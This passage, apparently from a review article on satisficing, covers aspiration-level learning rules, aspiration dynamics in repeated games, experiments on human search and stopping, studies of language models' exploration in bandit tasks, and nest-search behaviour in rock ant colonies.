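To escape, the agent must also be ambitious, either by starting with a very high level or by occasionally raising its level to a fixed amount h above the best average so far. Suppose it has used the first policy 20 times and raises its level to 50. That policy now scores −200, so the agent tries the other one and receives 70. Its level then rises to 60, where the first policy scores −400 and the second scores 10, so the agent stays with the second policy, which is better.

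Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a result for each kind of ambition, assuming that a policy's payoffs are independent draws from an unchanging distribution with a finite average and variance:

- For any given set of policies, a realistic agent that starts with a high enough level will, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, come to use the best policy almost all the time. How high the level must be depends on the policies, so no single starting level is high enough for every problem.
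- A realistic agent that keeps raising its level now and then will come to use the best policy almost all the time with probability 1, wherever its level starts. It must never stop doing this, but the share of steps on which it does so must shrink to zero.

They conclude that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations".

A high level that never falls also keeps the agent from settling on the better policy. If the level stayed at 100, each use of the policy that pays 40 would lower its score by 60, and each use of the one that pays 70 would lower its score by 30. To keep the scores about equal, the agent would use the better policy only two thirds of the time. With a level of 1,000, it would use both almost equally often, because each use would lower either policy's score by about the same amount.

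The proof depends on adding up how far each policy's payoffs fall above or below the agent's level, instead of averaging the payoffs. Suppose the best policy has averaged only 30 over three uses because of bad luck, while another has averaged 50 over ten. When the agent raises its level to 60, the best policy's total is −90 and the other's is −100, so the agent goes back to the best policy. An agent that compared averages might never do so, which is another example of the hot stove effect.

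The result for high starting levels depends on the agent judging old payoffs by its current level. If it remembered only how disappointed it was at the time, a very high starting level could give the best policy such a low score that the agent never returned to it. The result for repeated ambition would still hold.

Both results describe the long run, and neither limits how long the agent may spend with an inferior policy. They also require a finite list of policies. With an unlimited supply and a high level, the agent would keep trying new ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a similar result for prices and quantities, where a seller who tries a price of $20 also learns something about $20.01. But *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* shows that the result fails in general when the agent treats policies as similar to one another. Under some similarity measures, the agent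 ends up using only policies at the edges of the range, such as the lowest and highest prices. Changing both the similarity measure and the rule for adjusting the level restores the result.

### Several goals without a common unit

An agent with several goals may be unable to add them up into one payoff, like the person comparing jobs in the earlier example. One of the best-known theories of this case is aspiration adaptation theory, which the German economist Reinhard Selten published in 1998. Wall traces the theory to Simon's work.

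Selten's agent has a separate level for each goal and changes these levels in fixed steps. It doesn't need to know how much of one goal is worth how much of another. It needs only an order of urgency, which determines the goal it tries to raise first, and a retreat goal, which it lowers when it can't meet all its levels at once. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If no available option meets all the levels, it lowers the retreat goal by one step.
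2. If some option does, it raises the most urgent goal that it can raise by a step while still meeting the others.
3. When it can't raise any goal, it stops, and its final levels are the starting point for its next decision.

Suppose someone wants a salary of at least $50,000, a commute of at most 20 minutes and at least 25 days' holiday. One available job pays $50,000 and offers 25 days but has a 40-minute commute. Another pays $45,000 and has a 20-minute commute and 30 days' holiday. Neither meets all three levels. If salary is the retreat goal, the person lowers the minimum salary to $45,000, which makes the second job acceptable, and then raises the holiday level to 30 days. If the commute is the retreat goal, the person raises the limit to 30 minutes and then to 40, and takes the first job.

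The choice of retreat goal therefore determines which job the person takes, and the person never has to decide how much salary a minute of commuting is worth. If a third job later offers $50,000, a 20-minute commute and 30 days' holiday, the person who took the second job can raise the salary level again and will take the third.

Unlike Simon's house owner, this agent keeps searching after it finds an option that meets its levels. It ends with an option that no other beats by a full step on one goal without falling short on another. To do this, it has to know whether any option meets a given set of levels. That is easy to check for two jobs, but an agent that hasn't yet seen its options can only guess.

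### Levels that no policy can reach

If an agent's level is fixed and too high, its search never settles. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, explain why by rewriting the score that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi use as an estimate of each policy's value:

estimate = (1 − s) × level + s × average payoff

Here s is the share of all trials that the agent has given to the policy. The aspiration level acts like a prior belief about every policy, and a policy needs a large share of the trials to override it. So when every policy's average is below the level, the policies with few trials look best.

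The formula also implies that a policy looks better the longer the agent goes without using it. In one simulation, one policy succeeded 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, and the level was 0.6. The program alternated between them for 100 steps and then always used the one with the higher estimate. By the formula, the worse policy's estimate should be about 0.4 after 100 steps and 0.58 after 1,000, because its share of the trials falls from one half to one twentieth. Shinriki and colleagues call this pseudo-forgetting because the program still has all its data.

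Pseudo-forgetting doesn't make a satisfied agent return to an abandoned policy, because its estimate of that policy rises only as far as the aspiration level. But if the average of the policy in use sank to 0.55 after 1,000 steps, the agent would try the abandoned one again. In other models of forgetting, old estimates also drift, but towards a default that doesn't depend on the current aspiration level. Shinriki and colleagues therefore suggest an experiment that changes only an animal's aspiration level, for instance by making the animal hungrier, to see whether the values of abandoned options change too. They have not yet compared their model with behaviour.

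For levels that are too high, they propose a correction based on evidence. Let M be the highest average so far and r the average of another policy after n trials. That policy justifies a level of

M + (M − r) × t/(1 − t), where t = exp(−nD)

and D measures how badly the policy's results fit a true success rate of M. The agent takes the highest level that any of the other policies justifies, but never goes above its original level. Suppose the best average is 0.7 and the only other policy has averaged 0.4. The level is about 0.89 if that policy has had 5 trials, 0.75 after 10 and 0.71 after 20. The agent is thus ambitious while another policy might still be better and becomes realistic as that grows unlikely.

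Shinriki and colleagues tested the correction on eight policies with random success rates and averaged the results over 1,000 simulations. With a fixed level of 1, which demands success every time, the losses compared with the best policy grew in proportion to the number of steps. With the correction, they were much smaller, and smaller than those of an improved version of Sat-UCB. The tests covered only payoffs of 0 or 1 and success rates that never changed. The rule is promising but has no guarantee, because the proof that losses stay finite for a well-chosen fixed level doesn't extend to a moving one.

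An agent that is dissatisfied with its policy may keep it even after finding a better one. *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes* (Attouch and Soubeyran, 2009) studies an agent that loses points when it switches policies. It switches only if the gain per step, multiplied by the number of steps for which it will use the new policy, is at least some fraction of that loss. Suppose the agent would lose 30 points by switching, and the gain must be at least the full loss. It won't leave a policy worth 40 points per step for one worth 45 that it will use for four steps, because it would gain only 20 points. It would switch if the gain had to be at least half the loss, or 15 points.

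Such an agent can settle permanently on a policy that falls short of its aspiration level. It may not even reach a local peak, because a neighboring policy that is only slightly better isn't worth switching to. Lowering the aspiration level would make the agent more content without changing what it does.

Wall simulated managers who adjust their aspiration levels and the number of options they are willing to examine. Each manager controls some of an organisation's yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. When Wall made the decisions more interdependent, the managers searched intensely and their aspiration levels swung up and down. The levels probably swung because one manager's new decision changed the results of the others, who then adjusted their own levels and searched as well. Some levels fell below zero. If the level is a required improvement, as in hill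 climbing, a negative level allows a change for the worse. This could help an organisation leave a local peak, but Wall warns that so much searching may be destabilising.

### When the other players respond

Game theorists study this problem in its simplest form with two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

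Two players with an aspiration level of 2 are satisfied when both cooperate. Suppose one of them searches anyway and discovers that defecting yields 5. The other now gets 0, which is below 2, and switches to defecting. From then on, both get 1.

If both players switch whenever their payoff is below 2, they now return to cooperation together. The player who searched has received 5 and 1 instead of 3 and 3, and has gained nothing. The other has received 0 and 1, and has lost 5 points. Two players who always chose the better reply to the other's last move would keep defecting, because defecting against a defector scores 1 and cooperating scores 0.

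Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) let the payoff level that satisfies each player change over time. Two players repeat a game with two actions each. A player switches actions only after receiving a payoff below its level, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. The levels slowly follow the payoffs the players receive, apart from occasional random shocks called trembles. If the levels move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time. The result applies to the prisoner's dilemma and some coordination games.

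Cooperation can last in the example because mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players as long as both levels are between 1 and 3. Any other outcome leaves at least one of them searching. A tremble that raises one player's level above 3 can interrupt cooperation, but the players are then dissatisfied with a payoff of 1 and keep switching until they both cooperate again.

The players need time for this, so the levels must move slowly. If the levels start at 3 and move 1 percent of the way to the payoff at each step, they are still at 2.2 after fifty steps of mutual defection. If they move halfway at each step, they fall to 1.06 after five steps, and a payoff of 1 almost satisfies the players. Trembles also help. If a tremble raises one player's level above 1, that player may try cooperating. This gives the other player 5 and raises the other player's level too, so mutual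 defection no longer satisfies either of them.

A falling level is useful against an opponent who always defects. A player with a fixed level of 2 would switch back and forth between payoffs of 0 and 1 and average 0.5. If the level can fall, it eventually gets low enough that the 1 from defecting is satisfactory but the 0 from cooperating isn't. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* develops a variation of the rule for agents that see only their own payoffs and proves that a hostile opponent can't exploit them.

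Cooperation also depends on meeting the same player again. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) studied a large population whose members meet new partners in every period. All members share one aspiration level, based on a statistic such as the average payoff. As the title indicates, cooperation in such a population can be partial. A defector's victim may start defecting too, but this usually hurts someone other than the original defector.

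### Players who keep looking while content

The players of Karandikar and colleagues rarely look for anything better while they are satisfied. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 2009, studied players who do. They know only their own actions and payoffs, and may not even know that they are playing a game. Each player has a usual action and an expected payoff, which serves as its aspiration level, and is in one of four moods:

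- A content player occasionally tries another action, with a small probability, and adopts it only if it pays more than expected. If the player's payoff changes when it hasn't tried anything, it becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall.
- A hopeful player repeats its usual action. If the payoff is still higher than expected, the player becomes content and expects the higher payoff from then on.
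- A watchful player also repeats its usual action, and becomes discontent if the payoff is still too low.
- A discontent player picks actions at random. At each step it may become content again, with a probability that can depend on how well it is doing, and it then adopts its latest action and payoff as its new standard.

The expected payoff rises after a confirmed success but falls only after a period of random search. Young needed the extra moods because a policy can become worse even when the player using it changes nothing. Under an earlier, simpler rule by Marden, Young and colleagues, players experimented and kept whatever gave a higher payoff, but this rule works only in a narrower class of games.

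Young proved that if all players follow his rule and experiment rarely enough, they will spend nearly all their time in a pure Nash equilibrium, where each player takes a definite action and none can gain by changing its own action alone. The game must have a finite number of actions and at least one such equilibrium. If it has more than two players, it must also be interdependent, meaning that any group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside the group.

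Without the last condition, a satisfied player can prevent the others from ever settling. Young describes a game in which a third player gets the same payoff whatever happens. If she starts out content, she never adopts a different action, because no experiment improves her payoff and nothing the others do changes it. If she is playing one of her two actions, the other players have no equilibrium to find, so they keep searching. An equilibrium would exist if she switched to her other action, and her payoff would stay the same.

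Mutual defection is the only pure Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so Young's players spend nearly all their time there, whereas those of Karandikar and colleagues mostly cooperate. Suppose each of Young's players experiments on 1 percent of steps when content. Mutual cooperation then lasts about fifty steps on average before one player tries defecting, gets 5 and keeps defecting. A player who tries cooperating alone gets 0 and goes back to defecting, so mutual defection ends only when two experiments happen at once or in close succession, which occurs only once in several thousand steps.

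Each defector's shortfall is zero as long as the other defects, but 2 points if both could change together. A player searching alone can never find that 2-point improvement.

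## What people and language models do in search experiments

Finding out whether people use a threshold takes an experiment that records more than their final choices. Caplin, Dean and Martin point out in *Search and Satisficing* (2011) that the satisficing model can fit any pattern of final choices if the search order can change. A satisficer with a threshold of $10 could take $12 from a set one day and $20 from the same set the next, because the options came up in a different order.

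Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions from the model that can be tested with a record of the search. A satisficer takes the last option they examined, unless they have examined them all. They are also more likely to stop when their best option so far is better. Someone who decides in advance to examine five options, like Stigler's shopper, may instead choose the second one, and what they find doesn't affect when they stop.

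The experimenter also has to vary the effort per look and the number of options left to tell a satisficer from an agent that calculates its reservation value. A calculated reservation value falls when each look takes more effort, but it doesn't depend on how many options are left if the agent can go back to earlier ones. A satisficer's threshold need not follow either pattern.

### Sums written as words

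Caplin and colleagues wanted options whose values they knew but their student subjects had to work out. Each option was a dollar amount written as a sum in words, such as "nine minus four plus two minus one", which is worth $6. When the sums used numerals, the students made almost no mistakes. A set contained 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with three or seven operations. Most amounts were small, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35. The students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand, so they didn't need to search to learn it.

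In the ordinary version, 22 students at New York University made 657 choices with no time limit and received the value of two choices picked at random. They missed the best option in almost 38 percent of rounds, and their choices were worth an average of $3.12 less per round than the best option.

A second version, with 76 subjects, recorded provisional choices. Subjects had up to two minutes and could change their selection at any time. They were paid for whichever option they had selected at a random moment, and they learned which moment only afterwards. So it was in their interest to always keep the best option found so far selected, and 58 said afterwards that they had done so throughout.

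| Options in the set | Operations per sum | Best option missed, ordinary version | Best option missed, provisional choices | Estimated threshold, provisional choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

Most subjects worked through the sums one at a time and switched when they found a larger one. For almost 70 percent of them, more than nine in ten switches went to a higher amount. Caplin and colleagues set aside eight subjects whose switches looked too random. For the rest, they estimated one threshold per treatment, allowing it to vary a little between decisions. Subjects kept searching below the threshold or stopped above it in about 86 percent of decisions with short sums and 78 percent with long ones, compared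 with the 50 percent expected from random choices.

This is good evidence for a threshold, but provisional choices don't show which sums a subject worked out and rejected. Someone who selects $16 and then checks ten more sums without finding a larger one looks the same as someone who stops at $16. Since a high amount is hard to beat, even a person who always checked the same number of sums would seldom switch after finding one. Caplin and colleagues reply that subjects who found a high amount with their first selection stopped quickly, which a fixed time limit wouldn't explain.

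Another possible explanation is that subjects checked every sum but made mistakes. Errors large enough to fit the final choices would have led subjects to miss the best option in 44 percent of rounds in the hardest treatment, but they missed it in 81 percent. Such errors would also have produced many more switches to smaller amounts than subjects made.

The subjects' thresholds only partly matched what they would have calculated from the theory of optimal search. The thresholds were lower for long sums, as they should be when each sum takes more effort to work out, but they rose with the number of options, which the theory doesn't predict. If the subjects had been stopping optimally, their thresholds would imply that working out one more short sum felt like losing about 36 cents when there were 10 on the screen and about 8 cents when there were 40.

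Part of this rise may come from the method. Caplin and colleagues counted a subject as having stopped only if the final selection wasn't the best in the set. In the easiest treatment, that happened in 14 of 123 rounds, so the $9.54 threshold depends on very few stops. Some of those subjects may also have worked through all ten sums and got one wrong.

As the two minutes passed, it became more likely that the computer had already fixed the payment, so a subject who calculated the best threshold should have lowered it during the round. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. They suggest that the subjects used a rule of thumb, as Simon proposed, and perhaps brought it from everyday life, where a large selection is a reason to look longer.

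The order in which subjects checked the options also affected whether they found the best one. Fifty-three percent of subjects worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they missed the best option more often when it was near the bottom. In another experiment, where the sums in a set differed in length, subjects tended to begin with the short ones.

### Snacks in three seconds

In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues recorded what people looked at as well as what they chose. Forty-one hungry students rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5. In each round, they then had three seconds to choose one snack from a display of 4, 9 or 16, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Afterwards they could eat their choice from one round, picked at random. If they had missed the deadline in that round, they lost $3.

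The study compared three stopping rules. Under the first, a subject looks at as many snacks as time allows and takes the best. Under the second, the subject stops at the first snack whose value is above a threshold. Under the third, a hybrid, the probability of stopping rises with both the time elapsed and the value of the best snack so far.

The probability of stopping rose gradually with the value of the snack and never exceeded 50 percent, even in the first two seconds, when the subjects still had time to look further. With an exact threshold, it would have jumped from almost 0 to 100 percent at some value. The subjects didn't use all the available time either. The hybrid rule fitted the data best.

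A group of satisficers with different thresholds would also produce the gradual rise, so it isn't strong evidence against satisficing. The 50 percent limit is harder to reconcile with satisficing. Any satisficer whose threshold can be met should stop at a snack with the top rating, but these subjects looked at another one at least half the time.

Participants were fairly good at choosing among the snacks they had seen, taking the best of these in 76 percent of rounds with 4 snacks and 69 percent of rounds with 16. Their main problem was that they saw too few. With 16 snacks, they looked at 5.5 on average, and these included their favourite in only 43 percent of rounds.

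Which snacks subjects saw depended on the display. In displays of nine, they were almost 60 percent more likely to choose the middle snack than a similar one elsewhere. They got 91 percent of the possible improvement over an average snack when their favourites were where they tended to look most, and 30 percent when their least favourite snacks were there.

The two experiments probably disagree partly because looking at a snack takes about a third of a second, while adding and subtracting eight numbers written as words takes much longer. Stopping at a good enough option therefore saves work with sums but almost none with snacks. The eye tracker also recorded glances that didn't change what the person would choose, which a record of provisional choices would have missed. Finally, Reutskaja and colleagues tested an exact threshold, while Caplin and colleagues allowed theirs to vary. A threshold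 that varies enough is hard to tell from the hybrid rule.

People don't always stop searching when they find something acceptable, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation. Sandorf and colleagues cite another eye-tracking study, by Stüttgen and colleagues, in which people kept looking after finding a satisfactory option, perhaps to confirm that it was a good choice.

Shoppers outside the laboratory may not use a threshold. Dean describes browsing records from 152,000 web users, including the bookshops that buyers visited in the week before a purchase. If buyers knew which book they wanted and used a threshold, a low price should have ended the search, but the prices they saw had no effect on whether they kept searching. Some also bought from a shop they had visited earlier. Both findings fit a plan to visit a fixed number of shops better than they fit a threshold.

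These buyers took the lowest price in 63 percent of purchases and paid an average of $2.60 more than the lowest price. Not knowing about cheaper shops doesn't fully explain this, because they paid $1.99 more than the lowest price among the shops they had visited. They may have cared about delivery or trusted one shop more. The records group all the shops into four categories, and the prices at shops where a person didn't buy are estimates from other purchases. Dean warns that the data can't separate the two rules well.

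### Choosing whether to search at all

Subjects in these experiments decided when to stop. In *When and how to satisfice*, Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017) also let them decide whether to satisfice, optimise or do neither. Each problem contained five hidden payoffs between 1 and 100, generated in a way that gave subjects no basis for assigning probabilities. A subject could take the lowest payoff for free, pay an amount K to get the highest, or pay a smaller amount k to ask whether any payoff reached a level the subject chose. After asking, the subject could ask again with another level, and then take the lowest payoff that met the highest level confirmed.

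Suppose the payoffs are 9, 18, 19, 55 and 75, k is 1 and K is 10. A subject who doesn't search gets 9. One who pays K for the highest payoff gets 65. One who pays k twice, to ask first about 40 and then about 70, gets 73, because 75 is the only payoff above 70.

Hey and colleagues were testing a theory by Manski, whose agent minimises the largest regret it could have. The agent should ask about the midpoint of the remaining range, because either answer then halves it. After m questions, the largest possible regret is

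mk + 99/2^m

If k is 5, this is lowest after four questions, at about 26. So the agent should pay for the highest payoff straight away if K is less than that, and otherwise ask up to four questions.

Forty-eight subjects solved 100 problems each. Their choice among the three strategies agreed with the theory in 56 percent of cases. Agreement would have been 39 percent if they had picked each strategy as often as they did but without regard to k and K. They declined to search in half the problems, although the theory recommended declining in only 17.5 percent. When the theory recommended asking questions, they asked the recommended number only 14 percent of the time and usually asked fewer.

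Participants did better at choosing an aspiration level, which was usually a little above the midpoint. So people seem to find it easier to set a sensible level than to decide whether to search at all.

These departures from the theory weren't necessarily mistakes. The subjects earned 31.8 units per problem on average, while the theory's rule would have earned 24.3. An agent that guards against the worst case gives up income whenever the worst case doesn't happen. Hey and colleagues suggest that the subjects may have been maximising their expected income, assuming all payoffs were equally likely.

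### How far people stop from the best threshold

When experimenters can calculate the best threshold, they usually find that people stop too soon. Schotter and Braunstein reported this in 1981, and many later experiments have had the same result. In *Learning while shopping* (2020), Casner measured the thresholds directly by asking 81 students, before each draw, to state the lowest value they would accept. The values drawn followed a bell curve with an average of 350 and a standard deviation of 100, and each draw cost 5 units.

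The best threshold was 475, which takes an average of 9.5 draws to meet. Most searches lasted fewer than five draws. The students' first thresholds were on average about 85 units from the best one, and most were too low.

The loss from this is small. A student with a threshold of 390 makes about 2.9 draws and nets about 442 units, compared with 475 for the best threshold. The difference is 46 cents at the experiment's exchange rate. Boredom could explain some of the low threshold, but 390 would be the best threshold only if each draw cost 23 units. Students would have to dislike making a draw as much as losing 18 units, or about 25 cents, which seems a lot for typing in a number.

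Casner found no sign that more risk-averse students searched less, and proposed that the task gives people too little reason to correct themselves. A student with a threshold of 350 usually ends with a decent payoff and never learns what further draws would have produced. Students were more likely to raise their threshold after a draw that fell just short of it, perhaps because they noticed how easily they could have ended up with a low value. But after a search that ended badly, they tended to start the next one with an even lower threshold. Their comments suggest that many saw a low threshold as the cautious choice.

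The students' thresholds fell slightly during a search, although the best threshold stayed at 475. In an earlier experiment by Brown and colleagues, a similar decline depended more on the time spent searching than on the number of draws, which suggests fatigue as a cause.

If the searcher doesn't know the distribution, thresholds should fall over time, because a low draw is evidence that later draws will also be low. In a second treatment, the distribution's average could be anything from 150 to 550, and the students' thresholds did fall faster. The best first threshold was 593, and the students' first thresholds were off by 185 units on average.

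Twenty-five of the 81 students regularly dealt with this uncertainty by setting a high threshold, keeping it for two or three draws to see what values were available, and then adjusting it, much as Simon's house seller does. These students earned more than the others, partly because they were academically stronger.

One objection to asking people for a threshold before every draw is that it makes them use one. Casner answers this with a 1998 study by Sonnemans, in which subjects designed their own search strategies and thresholds were among the most common choices. So people do seem to think in thresholds, even if they set them too low. Practice may not correct this, since Rapoport and Tversky found in 1970 that subjects still didn't search the best amount after weeks of training.

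### When a rejected option is gone

In the secretary problem, an employer interviews applicants in random order and learns only how each one compares with the earlier ones. The employer can't call back a rejected applicant, and succeeds only by hiring the best of all. With many applicants, the best rule is to reject the first 37 percent and then hire the first one who is better than everyone so far. This rule finds the best applicant 37 percent of the time.

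Here too, experimenters usually find that people stop early. *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* reports early stopping in two experiments where subjects earned more for choosing better applicants, so missing the best one wasn't a complete failure.

Here too, stopping early does little harm. An employer who rejects only the first 20 percent of applicants still hires the best one 32 percent of the time. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* describes Todd and Miller's suggestion that people use a shorter version of the optimal rule because it does nearly as well with fewer interviews. This is a sensible compromise if interviews take effort that the experimenter's formula leaves out.

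Early studies also found that people didn't improve with practice. Campbell and Lee tried richer feedback and financial rewards in 2006 and saw no learning. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues later ran a randomised experiment (*Learning To Stop Searching*) with thousands of players who faced the problem repeatedly. Players improved greatly within a few games and soon came close to the best possible performance. Stopping early is therefore unlikely to be a fixed trait, but people who sell a house or look for a job only a few times in their lives have little chance to learn this way.

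### Too little and too much exploration

People don't always search too little. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* (2014), Teodorescu and Erev repeatedly offered people a choice between a familiar option and a new one. How often participants explored depended more on what usually happened when they tried something new than on the average result.

Suppose a familiar option gives 0 points, while a new option loses 1 point nine times in ten and gains 20 points otherwise. The new option is worth 1.1 points on average, but people explore too little because most attempts fail. If new options instead gain 1 point nine times in ten and lose 20 otherwise, people explore too much, because trying one usually goes well even though it loses 1.1 points on average.

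Someone who relies on a few recent attempts would make both mistakes. The rare result has a 59 percent chance of not appearing in five attempts. Unlike someone in a learning trap, this person may have tried many options and still misjudge the value of trying another.

The same tendency could plausibly explain why Casner's students stopped early, though the experiment didn't test this. A student who already holds 450 would gain 8.3 units on average from another draw, which is more than the 5 it costs. But only about one draw in six is higher than 450, so the student would usually pay and get nothing.

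### People who seek the best

Psychologists have also asked whether some people settle less readily than others. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002), by Barry Schwartz and colleagues, introduced a questionnaire with 13 statements about how a person chooses. One statement describes checking other radio stations for something better even when relatively satisfied with the current one. People with high scores, called maximisers, tended to be less happy, less satisfied with life and more prone to regret.

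For *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz followed 548 students from 11 colleges as they looked for their first jobs after graduating. The maximisers' starting salaries averaged $44,515, compared with $37,085 for the others. Despite earning 20 percent more, the maximisers were less satisfied with their jobs and had felt worse during the search.

A higher aspiration level could produce this result. A person who holds out for more tends to end up with more, but is still disappointed if it falls short of the best they had imagined. But the students weren't assigned to search one way or the other, so the salary gap may partly reflect other differences between them. For instance, a student who expects good offers has more reason to hold out.

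The scale can be criticized for combining several traits. Nenkov and colleagues found in 2008 that its statements fall into three groups, which concern looking for alternatives, finding it hard to decide, and having high standards. These need not go together, since someone with high standards can still decide easily once an option meets them. In the same year, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse published a scale that focuses on wanting the best outcome, and scores on it were only weakly related to unhappiness. The unhappiness may therefore come more from indecision or endless comparison than from high standards.

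Both scales are questionnaires, so they don't measure how people actually search. Someone who claims always to want the best may stop as early as anyone else in an experiment like Casner's.

### Language models on exploration tasks

A language model can play a bandit game in text. The prompt describes the options and gives the results so far, and the model names its next choice. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 this way in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In the harder version of the game, one of five options succeeded 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent.

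Only one arrangement led to satisfactory exploration, in which GPT-4 was asked to reason in writing before each choice and given a ready-made summary of how each option had done. In most others, the model often stopped choosing the best option and never went back to it.

A simple learner that tries each option once and then always uses the one with the highest average would fail in the same way. In about 35 percent of games, the best option fails on its first trial while at least one of the others succeeds. The learner then never tries the best option again, because its average is zero and the average of an option that has succeeded once always stays above zero.

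*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), by Schmied and colleagues, examined the habit of settling too early in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever option appeared most often in its history, even if that option had done badly. The largest mostly avoided this error, but it settled too early on the best of the few options it had tried. The models could also describe the right choice in their written reasoning and then make a different one. Further training that rewarded reasoning that led to good choices made them explore more.

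*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared language models with people on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as earth and water to discover new ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 discovered fewer elements than people on average. OpenAI's o1, a newer kind of model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, discovered more.

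Knowledge of the world helps a lot in this game, since a player who knows that wet earth is mud can guess what a combination will produce. The names of the options in a bandit game give no such hints, so o1's success doesn't show that it would avoid settling too early there. The models in all three studies are also much older than those released in 2026, so the results may not apply to the newer ones.

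These games also differ from the experiments on people in that the model has to choose at every step and can't end the search to save effort. They can show that a model explores too little, but not whether it would stop at a sensible point if each look had a price. A version of Casner's task would test this directly, because the model would have to state a threshold before every draw and the experimenter could compare it with 475.

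## Ants, commuters and firms that already have a working policy

In most search experiments, people start with nothing and decide when to stop searching. An ant colony in a sound nest, a commuter with a regular route and a profitable firm have already stopped. The main questions for them are whether anything makes them search again and how they can do so without giving up what they have.

### Rock ants in a sound nest

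Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) nest in thin rock crevices, in colonies with one queen and up to about 400 workers. They prefer a dark cavity with a high ceiling and a narrow entrance. Researchers can house a whole colony between two glass slides and so control the quality of its nest.

Dornhaus, Franks and colleagues (2004), in *Ants move to improve*, found that ant colonies left undamaged nests when a new site was a sufficient improvement on the old one. Most other social insects rarely move unless something destroys their nest, probably because moving takes time and energy and exposes the colony to predators, according to *Emigration speed and the production of sexuals in colonies of the ant Temnothorax crassispinus*.

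In *Migration control*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2016) kept 30 ant colonies in poor nests for a week and then gave each one access to an excellent nest, leaving the old nest intact. When the new nest was 10 centimetres away, a scout found it after 12 minutes on average, but the colony took 69 minutes to commit to moving. At 30 centimetres, the averages were 14 minutes and 116 minutes.

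After a scout finds a site, she inspects it, goes home and leads one nestmate to it in a slow procedure called a tandem run. The nestmate inspects the site herself and may then lead others. Scouts wait longer before recruiting to a poor site, so numbers build up faster at a good one. When enough ants are in the new nest, often about a dozen, the scouts commit to it and switch from leading nestmates to carrying the rest of the colony, which is about three times as fast.

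The colony can therefore test a new nest while it keeps the full benefit of the old one. In O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues' experiment, only 1 to 3 percent of the ants were in the new nest when the first tandem run began. An agent in a bandit problem cannot do this, because it can use only one policy at a time. Dornhaus and colleagues also found that colonies in intact nests waited for more scouts to agree on a site than colonies whose nests had been destroyed. They could wait because the rest of the colony was safe in the old nest.

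An ant colony can end up in the better nest without individual ants comparing nests. The University of Bristol describes tests with a poor nest nearby and a good one further away. Of the ants that visited the poor nest first, 41 percent later switched to the good one, while only 3 percent switched the other way. Very few went back and forth. The researchers concluded that each ant has its own threshold for an acceptable nest. If so, each ant is a satisficer, but the colony chooses much as a maximiser does.

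### How much a contented colony searches

In *Economic investment by ant colonies in searches for better homes*, Doran, Pearce and colleagues (2013) housed 15 ant colonies in nests of five different qualities, with no new nest to find. The average probability that an ant went scouting fell as the quality of its current nest rose.

Doran, Stumpe and colleagues (2016), in *Exploration adjustment by ant colonies*, studied the same behaviour in more detail. Ten colonies each lived in each of the five nests for a week and then had access to an empty arena, which a camera filmed for four and a half hours. Tracking software recorded 6,491 trips over the 50 sessions. Colonies made the most trips from the poor nests and the fewest from the excellent ones. The total distance and time they explored differed little among the three nests in between.

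As nests improved, colonies searched less because they made fewer trips, though individual trips became slightly longer and slower. The ants that still went out may have been the hardest-working scouts, but the software couldn't tell whether the same ant had gone out several times.

Some of the difference may be due to entrance size. The poor nest's entrance was 60 millimetres wide, compared with 4 millimetres or less for the others, so more ants may simply have wandered out. Entrance size can't explain why colonies made fewer trips from the excellent nest than from the good one, because these had the same entrance and differed only in that the excellent nest was dark.

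The calculation of when search is worthwhile predicts this decline, since a colony in a good nest has less to gain from searching. But no ant has to calculate anything. Suppose that nests have values from 0 to 100, that 100 ants have thresholds spread evenly across that range, and that each ant scouts if the nest's value is below her threshold. Then 60 ants will scout from a nest with a value of 40, and 20 will scout from a nest with a value of 80. Counting trips can't show whether the decline happens this way or because every ant adjusts her own effort.

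Scouting from a satisfactory nest also helps if the colony has to move later. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010), in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, let colonies in good nests explore their surroundings for a week before being forced out. In one experiment, with 24 colonies in the final analysis, colonies moved into a good nest faster when they had been able to visit it beforehand. They explored faster only towards the nest they knew. In another, with 22 colonies and a choice between a good and a mediocre nest, those that already knew both nests moved faster and chose more accurately, although a colony usually has to give up some accuracy to gain speed.

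Ant colonies also remember bad sites. Franks, Hooper and colleagues (2007) found in *Reconnaissance and latent learning in ants* that colonies that had spent a week near an inferior nest tended to avoid it when they had to move. Avoiding such sites saves time, but a colony could miss one that has improved since its scouts inspected it.

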